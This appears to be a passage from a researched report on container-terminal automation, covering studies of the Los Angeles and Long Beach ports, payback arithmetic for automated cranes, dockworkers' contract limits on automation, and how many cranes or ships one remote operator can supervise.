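The Pacific Maritime Association, which represents the employers, sponsored the first study, by Nacht and Henry, published in 2022 shortly before talks on a new labour contract. The association's chief executive told gCaptain at the time, "If we do nothing, we're done." The dockworkers' union, the ILWU, paid for the second, *Someone Else's Ocean* (Flaming and Burns 2022), which came out two days before the old contract expired. The California Workforce Development Board, a state agency, commissioned the third, by the UCLA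 Labor Center, under a state law. The study's advisory panel included both employers and the union.

The employers' study reports that paid hours rose by 31.5% at the two automated terminals between 2015 and 2021, and by 13.9% at the manual ones. The union's study estimates that automation eliminated 572 full-time jobs a year in 2020 and 2021. Both can be right, because the number of containers at the automated terminals more than doubled while paid hours rose by less than a third, so each container needed at least a third less labour. Flaming and Burns were estimating how much work there would have been without automation. Michigan Public (2022) points out that the union's members had not lost their jobs. Their contract guaranteed a base wage, and the pandemic had brought plenty of cargo.

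The automated terminals' share of the two ports' containers rose from 9% in 2013 to about 18%, mostly at the expense of conventional terminals, according to the UCLA Labor Center's account of the union's study. This is the best modern evidence that manual terminals lose business to automated ones.

But the manual terminals lost share without shrinking. Total traffic at the two ports grew by more than 30% between 2015 and 2021. If the automated share was still about 9% in 2015, the manual terminals handled roughly 17% more containers in 2021 than in 2015. That fits the 13.9% rise in their paid hours.

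The automated terminals had advantages besides automation. Long Beach Container Terminal was part of a $1.4 billion redevelopment, which gave it new facilities as well as new cranes. Many terminal operators in the two ports also belong to shipping lines, and a line has reason to send its ships to its own terminal whether or not the terminal is automated. Nobody has separated the effects of these advantages from the effect of automation.

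The employers' larger worry was that Los Angeles and Long Beach were losing cargo to other ports. One rival that Nacht and Henry name, Savannah, has no automated terminals. Automation also could not close much of the cost gap they describe. They cite estimates that shippers could save up to $600 a container by using Canadian ports and up to $1,000 by using East and Gulf Coast ports. If automation saved $20 per TEU, or $40 on a forty-foot box, it would make up less than 7% of the $600 difference. Their argument about space is stronger, because the two ports have little room to expand and a port consultant expected them to be full by 2028.

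The UCLA study found doubts about automation even among terminal operators, one of whom did not want to be "the guinea pig". It relies largely on interviews and on earlier work, including McKinsey's and the International Transport Forum's, so it should not count as a separate measurement of productivity.

### How long the cranes take to pay for themselves

Suppose an automated terminal costs $600 million more to build and equip than a manual one, but saves $20 on each TEU it handles. At 3 million TEU a year, it saves $60 million a year and recovers the extra cost in 10 years. At 1 million TEU a year, it saves $20 million a year, and recovering the extra cost would take 30 years, by which time the first cranes would probably be worn out.

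These figures are illustrative, but they show why the operators who spoke to GAO expected to wait 10 to 20 years or more, and why one person put the minimum traffic at 2.5 to 3 million TEU. The figures leave out the return that investors could earn elsewhere. At McKinsey's norm of 8%, investors would expect $48 million in the first year on $600 million, which would leave $12 million of the $60 million saving to pay down the capital.

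| Case | Saving per year | Years to recover the cost | Years if investors also earn 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million TEU, $20 saved per TEU | $60 million | 10 | 21 |
| 1 million TEU, $20 saved per TEU | $20 million | 30 | Never |
| 3 million TEU, but slower cranes reduce the saving to $15 | $45 million | 13 | Never |
| Traffic falls to 2.4 million TEU | $48 million | 12.5 | Never |
| 3 million TEU, and the port authority pays half the extra cost | $60 million | 5 | 7 |

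If traffic falls by a fifth, an automated terminal that would have recovered its investment slowly may never recover it. A manual terminal could hire fewer dockworkers for each shift, where its labour contract allowed, but an automated terminal has already paid for its cranes.

A terminal may automate profitably even when the project as a whole earns a poor return, because the port authority may pay for much of it. Nacht and Henry say that TraPac invested $700 million in automation, but the UCLA Labor Center says most of that money came from the Port of Los Angeles, to pay for infrastructure. It also says that the port authority made the $1.4 billion investment at Long Beach, while the terminal operator bought its own automated equipment.

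The same arithmetic shows how an automated rival can hurt a manual terminal. In the first case, the extra capital costs about $20 per TEU if the owner spreads it over 20 years at 8%, which cancels out the saving. If both terminals have to recover their full costs, neither can undercut the other. But once the owner has spent the money, the automated terminal can lower its price by almost $20 and still cover its running costs. The manual terminal might therefore lose a price war even though automating was a poor investment for its rival.

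### Do the results from 2025 and 2026 change the picture?

McKinsey finished its survey just before Shanghai opened Yangshan Phase IV, and critics of the older studies can fairly say that the technology has improved since. Phase IV shows that a terminal can be both automated and very busy. It handled more than 8 million TEU in 2025, nearly three times the highest threshold reported to GAO.

It is harder to tell whether its cranes are fast. The city government says the terminal is about 30% more efficient than traditional operations, but that could equally mean containers per worker or containers per crane. If the average box is 1.6 TEU, the 29 quay cranes moved about 5 million boxes in the year. If each crane worked 70% of the time, it handled about 28 boxes an hour. It may have made only 22 or 23 lifts an hour, because a crane can often lift two twenty-foot boxes together. These assumptions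 could be far off, but the result is close to the older figures for automated cranes and well below the high 30s.

Yangshan Phase III, which is older and was designed for human drivers, has evidently not lost its trade to its automated neighbour. It passed 10 million TEU for the first time in 2025, according to Container News' *Port of Shanghai handles 55.06 million TEUs in 2025*. However, the port's operator has since added automated systems across its terminals.

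The World Bank and S&P Global publish an annual index of how long container ships spend in port, adjusted for ship size and the number of containers loaded and unloaded. Yangshan came first in 2024. PortNews' *Fuzhou tops the 2025 Container Port Performance Index* (2026) lists the top five for 2025 as Fuzhou, Dalian, Salalah in Oman, Mawan and Chiwan.

China has built several large automated terminals, but its ports' high scores do not settle the question in favour of automation, because the index ranks whole ports, many of which have both automated and manual terminals. The index also counts time at anchor, which depends on weather, tides and late ships as well as cranes. Chinese ports also have an advantage because they export so much, and export containers are easier to stack in the right order than imports. Container News' *The Fuzhou Formula* gives this as one of the main reasons for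 China's results.

Ports elsewhere have risen quickly in the index, and the World Bank does not credit driverless cranes for it. It describes five ports in developing countries that had improved strongly by 2024: Dakar, Jawaharlal Nehru Port in India, Mersin in Turkey, Port Said in Egypt and Posorja in Ecuador. It attributes their progress to changes such as longer quays, new cranes, more yard space and better software. Port Said, which ranked third in the world that year, also benefited from handling fewer ships during the Red Sea crisis.

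The newer data therefore do not overturn the older findings, but they do show that a port with a large automated terminal need not be slow. To show that automation makes a terminal faster, researchers would have to compare similar terminals, or the same terminal before and after automation, using crane rates and costs that operators rarely publish.

### Which manual terminals are at risk

A manual terminal is at a disadvantage when it has more customers than space. If it cannot expand, it has to turn cargo away, and an automated neighbour that handles 44% more containers per acre can take that cargo. A terminal that cannot recruit enough dockworkers has much the same problem. High wages and steady traffic of around 3 million TEU or more also favour automation, though at that volume the advantage may be small after the cost of the cranes.

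Automation itself poses little threat to smaller terminals. At 1 million TEU a year, the saving in the example would not cover the return that investors expect. The case for automating is weaker still where wages are low. A port with room to grow can often gain more from another quay crane or longer opening hours. Longer hours were a popular suggestion among the people the UCLA researchers interviewed.

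Automation is also easier to justify at a new terminal than at an existing one. An operator starting on empty land has to buy cranes anyway and can lay out the site for automatic ones. One operator told GAO that it would not have automated without acquiring undeveloped land. The owner of a working terminal would have to close part of it and lose income during the rebuild, so it can make sense to keep an old terminal manual and automate a new one beside it.

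Captive cargo also protects a manual terminal. This is cargo with no practical alternative port, such as furniture for shops in the port's own city. A terminal that handles mostly captive cargo can be somewhat slower or more expensive than distant rivals and still keep its customers. The International Transport Forum considers such terminals, which face weak competition, the better candidates for automation because their traffic is predictable enough to repay the investment.

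Transhipment terminals, which transfer containers between ships, face the strongest competition because a shipping line can move that business to another port. The International Transport Forum advises them to stay flexible and avoid heavy automation. But one person told GAO they thought transhipment was simpler to automate because no trucks or trains are involved, and the Port of Singapore cited its large share of transhipment as a key reason for automating. Both arguments may be sound, because Singapore is so large that it could probably lose a customer and still keep its machines busy, while a smaller hub could not.

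Comparisons between existing terminals can make automation look better or worse than it is. Companies tend to automate where they expect growth and have money to spend, so automated terminals are often newer, with deeper water and larger quay cranes, which makes automation look better. Leaving out failed projects has the same effect. Auckland, the most productive port in Oceania before its automation project, returned to manual operation in 2022. Other comparisons may make automation look worse, because some surveys covered automated terminals in their first years, when staff were still learning to run them, and those terminals may since have improved.

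## Dockworkers' contracts that limit automation, 1960 to 2026

Many American terminals still have drivers in their cranes, partly because automation has brought weak returns and partly because of labour contracts. The International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU), whose contract covers dockworkers from Washington State to California, has accepted machines since 1960 in return for money and guarantees. The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) won limits on automation in its contract, which covers dockworkers from Maine to Texas and runs until September 2030.

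### What West Coast employers bought in 1960

Some West Coast work rules of the 1950s protected jobs by creating work. Dockworkers could insist on handling cargo a second time even if it had arrived packed on pallets. In a practice called "four-on four-off", half a gang rested while the other half worked.

In October 1960 the employers paid to be released from these rules. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) allowed them to change working methods, use labour-saving devices and stop hiring "unnecessary men". If an employer and the union disagreed about how many people a new method needed, the employer could use its own number until the dispute was over.

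In return, the employers promised $5 million a year for five and a half years. With $1.5 million already in the fund, the total came to $29 million. Part of the money guaranteed fully registered dockworkers a set number of paid hours a week if new methods reduced their work, but not if trade slumped.

The employers also agreed not to impose an excessive workload on any individual. In 1963, according to Air Freight News, the union complained that employers were overworking its members instead of buying machines, and it demanded forklifts. Its members had already accepted mechanization, but some were still lifting cargo by hand.

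Trade boomed in the early 1960s, partly because of the Vietnam War, and the fund still held $13 million when the agreement ended in 1966. FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront* reports that the union paid it out in bonuses of $1,200 and that the next agreement dropped the guarantee of 35 hours a week. Mechanization was a central issue in the strike that began in 1971 and closed West Coast ports for a total of 134 days.

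In November 1960, arbitrators ordered New York employers to compensate dockworkers by paying up to $1 a ton on containers that workers outside the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) had packed or unpacked away from the pier. These payments grew with container traffic, whereas the West Coast fund received a fixed sum however many containers arrived. The award is an appendix to the *Master Contract*, the current agreement between the ILA and the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), which represents East and Gulf Coast employers.

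### Robots allowed, with minimum crews

The ILWU agreed in 2008 that employers could automate terminals, in return for what the Pacific Maritime Association (2025) calls "substantial benefits". In their *Pacific Coast Longshore Contract Document*, which runs until July 2028, the union and the association accept that robotic terminals displace "traditional longshore work and workers". The union may not interfere with labour-saving devices, but employers should discuss major changes in advance.

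The union's members maintain and repair the machines that replace dockworkers. Since July 2026, mechanics have earned $73.56 an hour, 25% more than the basic rate of $58.85, according to the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2022). Registered workers who cannot get full-time work can still qualify for a guaranteed weekly income.

Since 2022, the contract has also set minimum crews for terminals that introduce automated equipment. It requires at least one mechanic for each quay crane, one for every two automatic stacking cranes and one for every four guided vehicles. A terminal with the same equipment as Yangshan Phase IV would need about 128 mechanics across all its shifts, though the employer could lay some off if traffic fell.

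Employers may not operate cargo machines from outside the terminal, so they cannot move remote operators' jobs to a cheaper city or share one control room among several terminals. They also agreed not to introduce machines that attach or remove cones (the metal locks between stacked containers) if the machines would displace dockworkers under the cranes.

Individual projects have still caused disputes. The Pacific Maritime Association (2019) wrote to the Port of Los Angeles about one project, the automation of APM Terminals' Pier 400, and argued that its agreements with the union allowed automation. The association adds that the arbitrator both sides appoint has upheld the contract's automation clauses. CBS News' *What do dockworkers do, and which parts of the job are automated?* now lists Pier 400 as one of three fully automated terminals in the United States.

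### The 2024 strike and the 2025 contract

About 45,000 ILA members struck for three days in October 2024. They returned to work after employers offered to raise top hourly pay from $39 to $63 over six years, but Fortune (2025) reports that the deal depended on an agreement about automation by 15 January 2025. The two sides reached that agreement a week early and signed the full contract in March.

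| | West Coast, 2022–2028 | East and Gulf Coasts, 2024–2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated terminals | Employers may build them | Employers may not build them |
| Quay cranes | At least two operators for each crane at newly automated terminals | No remote operation |
| Before new technology starts | Employers discuss major changes with the union | Employers need agreement or an arbitrator's award, normally before they buy anything |
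| Yard-crane operators | Minimum depends on the kinds of work under way | At least one for each new crane while the terminal serves ships and trucks at the same time |

The contract bans full automation but defines "fully-automated" narrowly, as "devoid of human interaction". The ban would arguably allow a stacking crane that works alone until a remote operator guides the last few inches.

The clause on yard cranes is much stricter. An operator may work remotely but must control the crane's vertical and horizontal movement whenever it handles cargo for a ship or a truck. The clause does not mention rearranging containers within the stack, so employers may argue that software can do this alone. Cranes already in use when the parties signed keep their existing arrangements.

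An employer who wants other new technology must notify the union and negotiate locally for up to 120 days. If that fails, a joint committee has 30 days to settle the dispute. If the committee fails too, the dispute goes to binding arbitration within another 30 days. The union can therefore delay a project by six months or more, but it cannot veto one that the contract permits. Apart from the minimum for yard cranes, the contract leaves crew numbers to negotiation or an arbitrator. It is therefore less definite than Fortune's report that ports would have to hire new workers when they modernized.

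The union can also demand an independent audit of technology that has been through this procedure. An operator that breaks the rules must pay $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. That might not deter a large terminal, since the one in the earlier example saved $60 million a year before the cost of its cranes. But if the operator refuses to acknowledge the violation, the union may withhold labour, which would cost the operator far more.

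### What each side wants from automation

West Coast employers want to automate partly because they lack space, and the Pacific Maritime Association says that many operators also need automation to meet zero-emission rules. In the east, according to Fortune (2025), port operators and shipping companies argued that American ports were falling behind Rotterdam, Dubai and Singapore. Both sides publicly welcomed the 2025 contract. The International Longshoremen's Association (2025) stressed that it protects current jobs, while USMX stressed that it provides a way to modernize the ports.

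The ILA's president, Harold Daggett, objects to automation partly because foreign companies profit from it. S&P Global (2023) quotes his complaint about Pier 400, which belongs to the Danish company Maersk: "Those are jobs lost in America and profits sent back to Copenhagen." Maersk replied that the number of dockworkers paid at Los Angeles and Long Beach had risen from 7,331 in 2019 to 7,550 in 2022. Those figures include anyone who worked at least one hour, so they don't measure how much work there was.

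Robert Atkinson, who heads a technology think tank, told CBS News that he would like to halve the labour in US ports within ten years, partly to make goods cheaper. The effect on prices would probably be small. If a terminal saved $40 on a forty-foot container holding 200 chairs and passed on the full saving, each chair would cost 20 cents less.

The federal government has mostly stayed out of the dispute over port automation. The Department of Transportation favours advanced technology in ports to strengthen supply chains, but GAO found few federal activities focused on port automation, though eight grant programmes could pay for some of it. The federal government generally neither owns nor operates ports, so the limits on automation are set mainly by employers and unions.

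### Why the limits can survive competition

The eastern contract applies along the whole coast, so a terminal in Savannah cannot undercut one in New York by installing machines the contract forbids. If the limits add $40 to the cost of a forty-foot container, an importer in New Jersey would probably pay more than that in extra road or rail costs to use a port outside the contract. Goods for Chicago are easier to divert, because they can come through ports on either coast or in Canada.

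A strike can also cost employers more than the limits do. In November 2026, about 250 security guards at Los Angeles and Long Beach nearly went on strike over their own contract. The six terminals involved handle about 85% of Long Beach's cargo and 33% of Los Angeles's, according to *More Than 110 Trade Groups Urge Deal as LA-Long Beach Port Strike* (Schuler, 2026). Thousands of other dockworkers could have refused to cross the picket lines. Trade groups representing importers, exporters and truckers feared for holiday shipments and warned that backlogs could last for months. The two sides reached a tentative agreement on 21 November (*Security Workers Reach Deal, Averting Strike at LA, Long Beach Ports*, 2026).

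The limits also cost employers little wherever automation would not have been profitable, which is probably the case at most US container ports. Levinson, in *Automation on the Docks*, suggests that union resistance may even help operators by making them choose technology more carefully. If so, the survival of these contracts is only modest evidence that unions can resist competition, because employers may have given up little that they wanted.

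### What weakens the limits

Competition has already forced one financial concession from the ILA. Shipping lines normally pay $5.10 a ton into funds for dockworkers' pay and benefits. In 2015 the union and employers cut this to 55 cents for Caribbean and nearby Latin American cargo at ports from Jacksonville to the western Gulf, because the full charge made it harder for lines using ILA labour to compete. The cut was worth $45.50 on a container with ten tons of cargo, slightly more than the $40 that automation saves in the example above. Similar pressure could therefore one day lead the union to loosen the automation clauses.

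The operator of a new terminal could also escape the limits by staying outside the contract, which binds mainly USMX's members and companies that sign up to it. The union has tried to close some of these gaps. A shipping line that sells its chassis (the trailers that carry containers by road) must make the buyer keep using ILA mechanics until September 2030. When an operator moves terminal work to another site in the port area, the work still belongs to the ILA.

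These clauses do not apply to ports abroad. Daggett has proposed a global alliance of dockworkers' unions against automation, which would extend the approach of a coast-wide contract to foreign rivals. The alliance would be much harder to hold together than such a contract, because a port that left could take cargo from those that stayed.

The law can weaken a union too. In Australia, DP World plans to introduce automated trucks at its four container terminals. The Maritime Union of Australia says this could threaten the jobs of up to 1,000 dockworkers, about 60% of those there. The Maritime Executive's *Australian Dockers Push Back on Automation and AI on the Waterfront* reports that the union cannot legally strike until its contract expires in 2028. Meanwhile, it is running advertisements, demanding a 28-hour week without loss of pay for workers whose jobs are at risk, and asking the government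 for more power to bargain over new technology.

According to a report written with the union, DP World would keep the savings rather than lower its charges. Dockworkers' share of the company's Australian revenue has fallen from about half to a third since 2019, according to the same report. That alone does not show that they earn less, because the share would fall by the same amount if revenue grew by half and total pay stayed level. But the prediction about charges is plausible where customers have few other terminals to use. This lack of alternatives also makes it easier for a port to afford limits on automation.

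### Does keeping the worker keep control?

A contract can preserve a job without giving the person who holds it much control over the machines. The job descriptions differ considerably.

| Job | Duties in the contract | Control over the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Operator of a new yard crane, East and Gulf Coasts | Controls vertical and horizontal movement during ship and truck work | Direct |
| Remote crane operator, West Coast | Works at a console on whatever operation the employer chooses | Direct, while handling a particular crane |
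| Automation clerk, West Coast | Monitors automated machines and resolves exceptions | Supervisory |
| Clerk in charge of stacking settings, West Coast | Maintains the settings that software uses to place containers, under management's direction | Over the settings, not individual moves |
| Mechanic at extended-warranty repairs, East and Gulf Coasts | Must be present, one for each member of the warranty staff | Possibly none |

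The mechanic comes closest to being paid only for being present, because the clause lists no duties, though local agreements or ordinary practice may give the mechanic real work. The West Coast contract forbids "witnesses" and "standbys" when someone who is not a dockworker drives a crane.

Automation clerks have real work to do but may have little time for each machine. The minimum is one clerk for each ship, one for the yard, one for rail work and two more while the terminal is open to trucks. A terminal with two ships, a train and an open gate needs at least six clerks, whether it has 20 stacking cranes or 120. Stopping a machine that has not reported a problem is also not in their job description. If clerks respond only to exceptions, they may not notice when software puts containers in the wrong place without reporting an error.

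On the West Coast, a terminal that is working only on ships needs at least four remote operators, two for each of two consoles, no matter how many cranes it has. On the East and Gulf Coasts, each new yard crane needs its own operator while ships and trucks are being served together, so an employer cannot spread one person's attention over more cranes during that work.

Even there, operators could keep their jobs but have control in name only. The parties agreed to use up-to-date technology to help operators, including sensors that position the load and systems that prevent collisions. According to an appendix, such tools let people work safely with gaps of only two inches between containers. As the tools improve, software may make most of the small corrections, and operators may have less and less to decide even though they still hold the joystick.

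## One operator supervising several cranes or ships, 2012 to 2026

The East and Gulf Coast contract gives each new yard crane its own operator for most work. Elsewhere, one person at a desk often supervises several cranes, and shipowners hope to run ships the same way. Whether one person can control several machines depends on how often each one needs help, how long the help takes and what the machine does while it waits.

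### At a crane desk

Remote crane operators work in an office with large screens and control levers. CGTN's *The Port's 'Playstation'* (2025) shows blackout curtains and chairs with cup holders in the room that serves Shanghai's Yangshan Phase IV terminal. At a terminal in Busan, South Korea, the operator sees a ship-to-shore crane from several camera angles and a diagram of the planned loading sequence, according to Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Remotely Operated Crane, Busan Container Terminal (BCT)*.

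Operators of automated yard cranes do much less driving. *Increasing Terminal Capacity by 10%* (Henriksson, Lin and Wang, 2020) describes a terminal in Tianjin, China, that converted 31 manual yard cranes. When a truck approaches, the control system sends the job to the crane. Sensors check that the truck is in the right place and stays still while the container comes down. If the truck does not arrive within the expected time, the system requests an operator, who can check the cameras and decide what to do.

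Once an operator takes over a crane, the connection has to carry live video. *Validating private 5G for remote and automated yard crane operations*, by the crane maker Konecranes, puts the longest acceptable delay between an event and its appearance on the screen at about 200 milliseconds, in which time a crane travelling at two metres a second moves 40 centimetres. Konecranes tested a private 5G network on six cranes at a working European terminal in 2025. Over about two months, the network's delay averaged 24 milliseconds, slightly above the target of 20, and operators saw distorted video only under extreme loads.

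If the control signal degrades or disappears, the crane automatically slows down or stops. This can strain the brakes and delay work, but a stationary crane is seldom dangerous.

### How many cranes one person covers

ABB, which makes crane-control systems, says one operator can supervise around 25 automated stacking cranes. At Tianjin, each operator supervises six. The numbers can differ this much because some terminals leave part of the process manual. An operator supervising 25 cranes has at most 2.4 minutes per hour for each, on average, compared with ten minutes for an operator supervising six.

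The Tianjin cranes average 30 moves an hour each, so an operator supervising six is responsible for a move every 20 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to check each one properly. This arrangement, called supervisory control, works only if the system detects the moves that need a person.

Ship-to-shore cranes still need much more attention, and ABB says each usually has its own operator. But The Straits Times (2017) describes technology at Singapore's Pasir Panjang terminal that lets one operator handle two. In 2021, the port of Qingdao in China introduced desks that can connect to any of its automated quay cranes. The port's owner said this could cut the number of operators by more than 70%, according to Xinde Marine News' *Qingdao Port sees new progress in quay crane control system* (2021). That would mean more than three cranes for each operator, but the figure is the owner's estimate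 of what the system makes possible rather than a record of staffing.

A terminal can also save labour without having anyone watch two cranes at once. Konecranes' *The megatrend* estimates that operators assigned to a single crane are idle for about 20% of their working time because their crane has no work. If operators can switch between cranes, eight could in principle do the work of ten, but they would have no spare time, so a terminal would probably need nine.

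### At a ship desk

The remote operations centre at Horten in Norway reproduces the ship's alarms, camera pictures and deck plans, according to WorkBoat365. Kongsberg says the chief engineer there can control the power system, ballast water and deck machinery of three ships.

A full set of screens for each ship would be too much for a shore crew supervising several ships to watch. SINTEF and Kongsberg are developing a display that normally shows only the most critical information about each ship. When a ship has a problem, the system alerts the crew and rearranges the screens to give a full view of that ship. If several ships have problems at once, another shore crew takes responsibility for some of them. This requires a second crew with time to spare, which reduces the saving from having one crew supervise several ships.

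How much the operator does varies with the system. On Europe's inland waterways, the operator steers. In Japan, according to *Taking the Lead in Autonomous Navigation*, the shore centre can send a new route, and the ship changes course to follow it. The Japanese operator has less to do from minute to minute, but a mistake in the route may take longer to show.

A person ashore also lacks some of the information available aboard. In *Exploration of safety risks in remote controlled sailing*, a study by the Dutch maritime research institute MARIN, Schipper and Hijdra (2025) point out that a remote operator cannot feel the vibration a boatmaster feels when a vessel enters shallow water. At night the operator cannot see the changes in the stern wave either, so the centre needs a working depth reading. The study also found that when a remote operator spoke on a vessel's radio, people in its wheelhouse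 could not hear what was said.

MARIN recommends a slow and deliberate handover. The boatmaster and the remote operator choose a straight stretch of water with no traffic, bridges or locks. They compare instrument readings, test the controls, set the engines to zero and bring the rudder close to the centre. An extra lookout watches the water while they are busy. The switch should require an action at both ends so that nobody can hand over a vessel by accident.

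MARIN checked the records of a 95.6-metre cargo vessel that sailed on the Rhine between September 2024 and March 2025. It found 14 handovers, six of them short tests, and no sign of an emergency around the other eight. That is mildly encouraging, but the vessel spent only seven hours under remote control in that period, far too little time to reveal a rare failure.

### When the ship loses its link

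A ship that loses its connection keeps moving and may be turning. Schipper and Hijdra assume that someone aboard would need at least three minutes to reach the wheelhouse, understand the situation and regain control. A vessel doing 15 kilometres an hour travels 750 metres in three minutes, and the river may have a bend or a bridge within that distance.

MARIN recommends that a competent person stay in the wheelhouse unless the vessel can hold a safe position or course by itself. A track pilot, which keeps an inland vessel on a planned line, is not enough because it cannot avoid other vessels or a bridge. A company quoted in Rotterdam Maritime Capital's *Remote sailing with less crew* runs four inland vessels much as MARIN recommends. The captain rests while an operator ashore steers, and a watchkeeper without a captain's qualification stays in the wheelhouse to warn the operator of anything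 unexpected.

Extra connections make a complete loss of contact less likely. MARIN considers three independent channels suitable and would end remote control when only one is left. But supposedly independent channels may fail together, for instance if they share a mast or satellite. Mobile networks are not reliable enough on their own. Bokern (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, measured signal strength on two German networks during remote-control trials and expected some data loss, especially on the 4G network.

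### From MUNIN to ships in service

MUNIN, a European research project that began in 2012, studied whether a merchant ship could sail with nobody aboard while an operator monitored it from shore. It put no crewless ship into service. *From desk to field* (Man, Lundh and colleagues, 2015) drew on earlier research that had identified the operator's awareness of the situation as a main difficulty.

The industry soon became more confident. BIMCO (2022), a shipowners' association, recalled that by 2016 the engine maker Rolls-Royce was saying remote-controlled ships were inevitable. Yara Birkeland, the small Norwegian container ship, entered commercial service in April 2022, and BIMCO expected the ship's crew to move ashore in 2023.

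The ship's managers have moved one job at a time to shore, starting with the chief engineer's. WorkBoat365 reports that they won approval to run that job from shore for one ship in July 2025 and for two ships per operator in October, then began the three-ship trial in February 2026. The navigator's job is due to move next, followed by the captain's, but SINTEF gives no date for either. The Norwegian ratio of three ships to one person therefore covers only machinery, and each ship still has its own people on the bridge.

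Bowman (2026), in *The Long Road to Autonomous Cargo Shipping*, reports that Yara Birkeland has made more than 175 voyages on its 11-mile route with three people aboard. Kongsberg had expected the crew to fall to two when the technician moved ashore. Either Bowman's figure is out of date or moving that job has not yet reduced the crew.

In late May 2026, SINTEF and its partners demonstrated in the Oslofjord that a shore crew could manage several ships as one fleet. They held the demonstration partly for regulators, so it is better evidence that the equipment works than that it is safe enough for daily use.

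The crewless survey vessel Reach Remote 1 came later than planned. BIMCO had expected it in 2023, and Kongsberg later gave 2024 as the date. SINTEF reports that the vessel needs 75% less crew than the larger ship it replaces.

Japan's MEGURI2040 programme began in February 2020 with the goal of making half the country's coastal fleet crewless by 2040. In early 2022, six ships made demonstration voyages, including a 490-mile trip by the cargo ship Suzaku through congested waters. The Nippon Foundation (2026) told the IMO that four ships have since entered commercial service with autonomous navigation. They include the container ship Genbu, which has carried regular cargo between Kobe and Tokyo since 30 January 2026.

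Genbu can navigate and dock by itself, as demonstrated at a Tokyo pier on 27 March. Like the other three ships, it still carries a crew.

During that demonstration, the shore centre near Kobe was supporting both Genbu and the passenger ferry Olympia Dream Seto, elsewhere in the country. The programme's sponsors describe this as a world first for commercial ships. But the accounts do not include the number of operators on duty, and using one operator for each ship would save little. A second centre, in a trailer, analyses the weather and monitors ships' equipment for abnormalities, according to The Nippon Foundation's *World’s First Fully Autonomous Passenger Ferry to Start Commercial Service in Japan* (2026).

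In the earlier phases of HGK Shipping and Seafar's trials of remote operation on inland waterways, all the shipmasters had to stay aboard. The newer permit in Flanders requires only one aboard, and an operator ashore steers for four hours, according to Transport Journal. Seafar's centre in Duisburg has desks for three skippers and one traffic controller, as Splash247's *Seafar starts up Germany’s first remote-controlled inland waterway shipping centre* reports. If each skipper steers one vessel, four people ashore cover three vessels at a time. Kia lists the move from one vessel per operator to several among the changes operators will have to make.

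### Why the ratio decides the saving

If each remote operator handles only one ship at a time, the owner is mostly paying someone ashore to do a job once done on board. Staffing a desk round the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, which is 4.2 people at 40 hours each, or about five once holidays and sickness are included. A small ship with two watchkeepers needs about four people for the same job if each spends as much time on leave as at sea, so an owner with one desk per ship may end up paying more people than before.

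An owner can save in other ways. A survey vessel with no crew can be much smaller because it needs no cabins or galley, but a cargo ship has to be big enough for its cargo. At HGK, an operator can steer one vessel for four hours and another for the next four, which saves labour without anyone watching two vessels at once. But when ships need supervision day and night, a large saving requires one person to cover several at once. Park, Johnsen and colleagues say this is the purpose of a remote centre planned for Estelle, an autonomous passenger ferry launched in Stockholm in 2023.

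Suppose an operator's desk costs $400,000 a year, and the people it replaces on each ship cost the same. With one ship per operator, the owner saves nothing. With three ships, the desk's cost per ship falls to about $133,000, with five to $80,000, and with ten to $40,000. Supervising three ships achieves two-thirds of the possible saving. Going from five to ten saves only another $40,000 per ship, which is about 90 cents a day per TEU of capacity on a ship the size of Yara Birkeland and half a cent on a 20,000-TEU ship.

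### How often two ships need help at once

Researchers who study people controlling groups of robots call the number of machines one person can attend to the fan-out. The formula is:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Neglect time is how long a machine can run without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator spends on it when it needs help. A ship that runs alone for 27 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of help gives a fan-out of (27 + 3) / 3 = 10.

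If each ship needs help 10% of the time, one operator can supervise at most ten, but ten is a poor target. It fills every minute of the operator's time and works only if the ships need help one after another, when in practice some will need it at the same time. If the ships need help independently, the chance that none of the ten needs it at a given moment is 0.9 to the tenth power, or 35%, and the chance that exactly one does is 39%. That leaves a 26% chance that two or more need help at once. With five ships, that chance is about 8%.

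Those percentages assume that somebody helps each ship immediately. With only one operator, ships have to queue, and a ship in the queue still needs help when the next one calls. The last column of the table shows the average wait if the times are exponentially distributed with averages of 27 and 3 minutes.

| Ships per operator | Saving per ship, per year | Two or more need help at once | Average wait for a single operator |
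|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | Never | None |
| 3 | $267,000 | 3% | 40 seconds |
| 5 | $320,000 | 8% | 1.6 minutes |
| 10 | $360,000 | 26% | 6 minutes |

When an owner increases the number of ships per operator from five to ten, the saving grows by an eighth and the wait nearly quadruples. A six-minute wait may not matter if the problem is a faulty pump, but it is far too long if another ship is crossing ahead.

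Correlated events are worse because all the ships need help at once. Suppose each of the ten ships still needs help 10% of the time, but always at the same time as the others, because one storm or satellite fault affects them all. The operator's average workload is the same, and two or more ships need help only 10% of the time instead of 26%. But all ten need help during that 10%, whereas with independent ships the chance of this at a given moment is one in ten billion. If each ship takes three minutes, the last waits 27 minutes.

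A reserve crew ashore works well when problems arise independently, because it can serve many operators who rarely need it. It helps less when every operator needs it at once, and not at all if the centre loses its connection. Japan's trailer could replace a centre damaged by an earthquake, but not within minutes unless it were already running.

### Experiments with remote operators

Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) ran the best experiment on how the number of ships affects supervision, reported in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*. They put 32 people, some navigators and some video gamers, at a simulated control desk. Each supervised either one ship or three for 5 or 30 minutes before something went wrong, then had 20 or 60 seconds to deal with it, with or without decision-support software. Everyone faced two incidents, one in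 which the system detected the danger and handed over control, and one in which the operator had to notice it.

People did worse when they had three ships to supervise, when they had less time, and when they didn't have the software. Navigators did no better overall than gamers. This supports SINTEF's hope that shore jobs could attract people who would not go to sea, at least for short, well-defined tasks. Longer monitoring bored people but had only a minor effect on their performance. However, thirty minutes is only about Mackworth's limit for effective watching, and a real shift lasts hours.

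The experiment is also small. If Veitch and colleagues divided the participants evenly, only eight people both supervised three ships and had 20 seconds. The experiment shows that three ships are harder to supervise than one, but not how many one operator can supervise.

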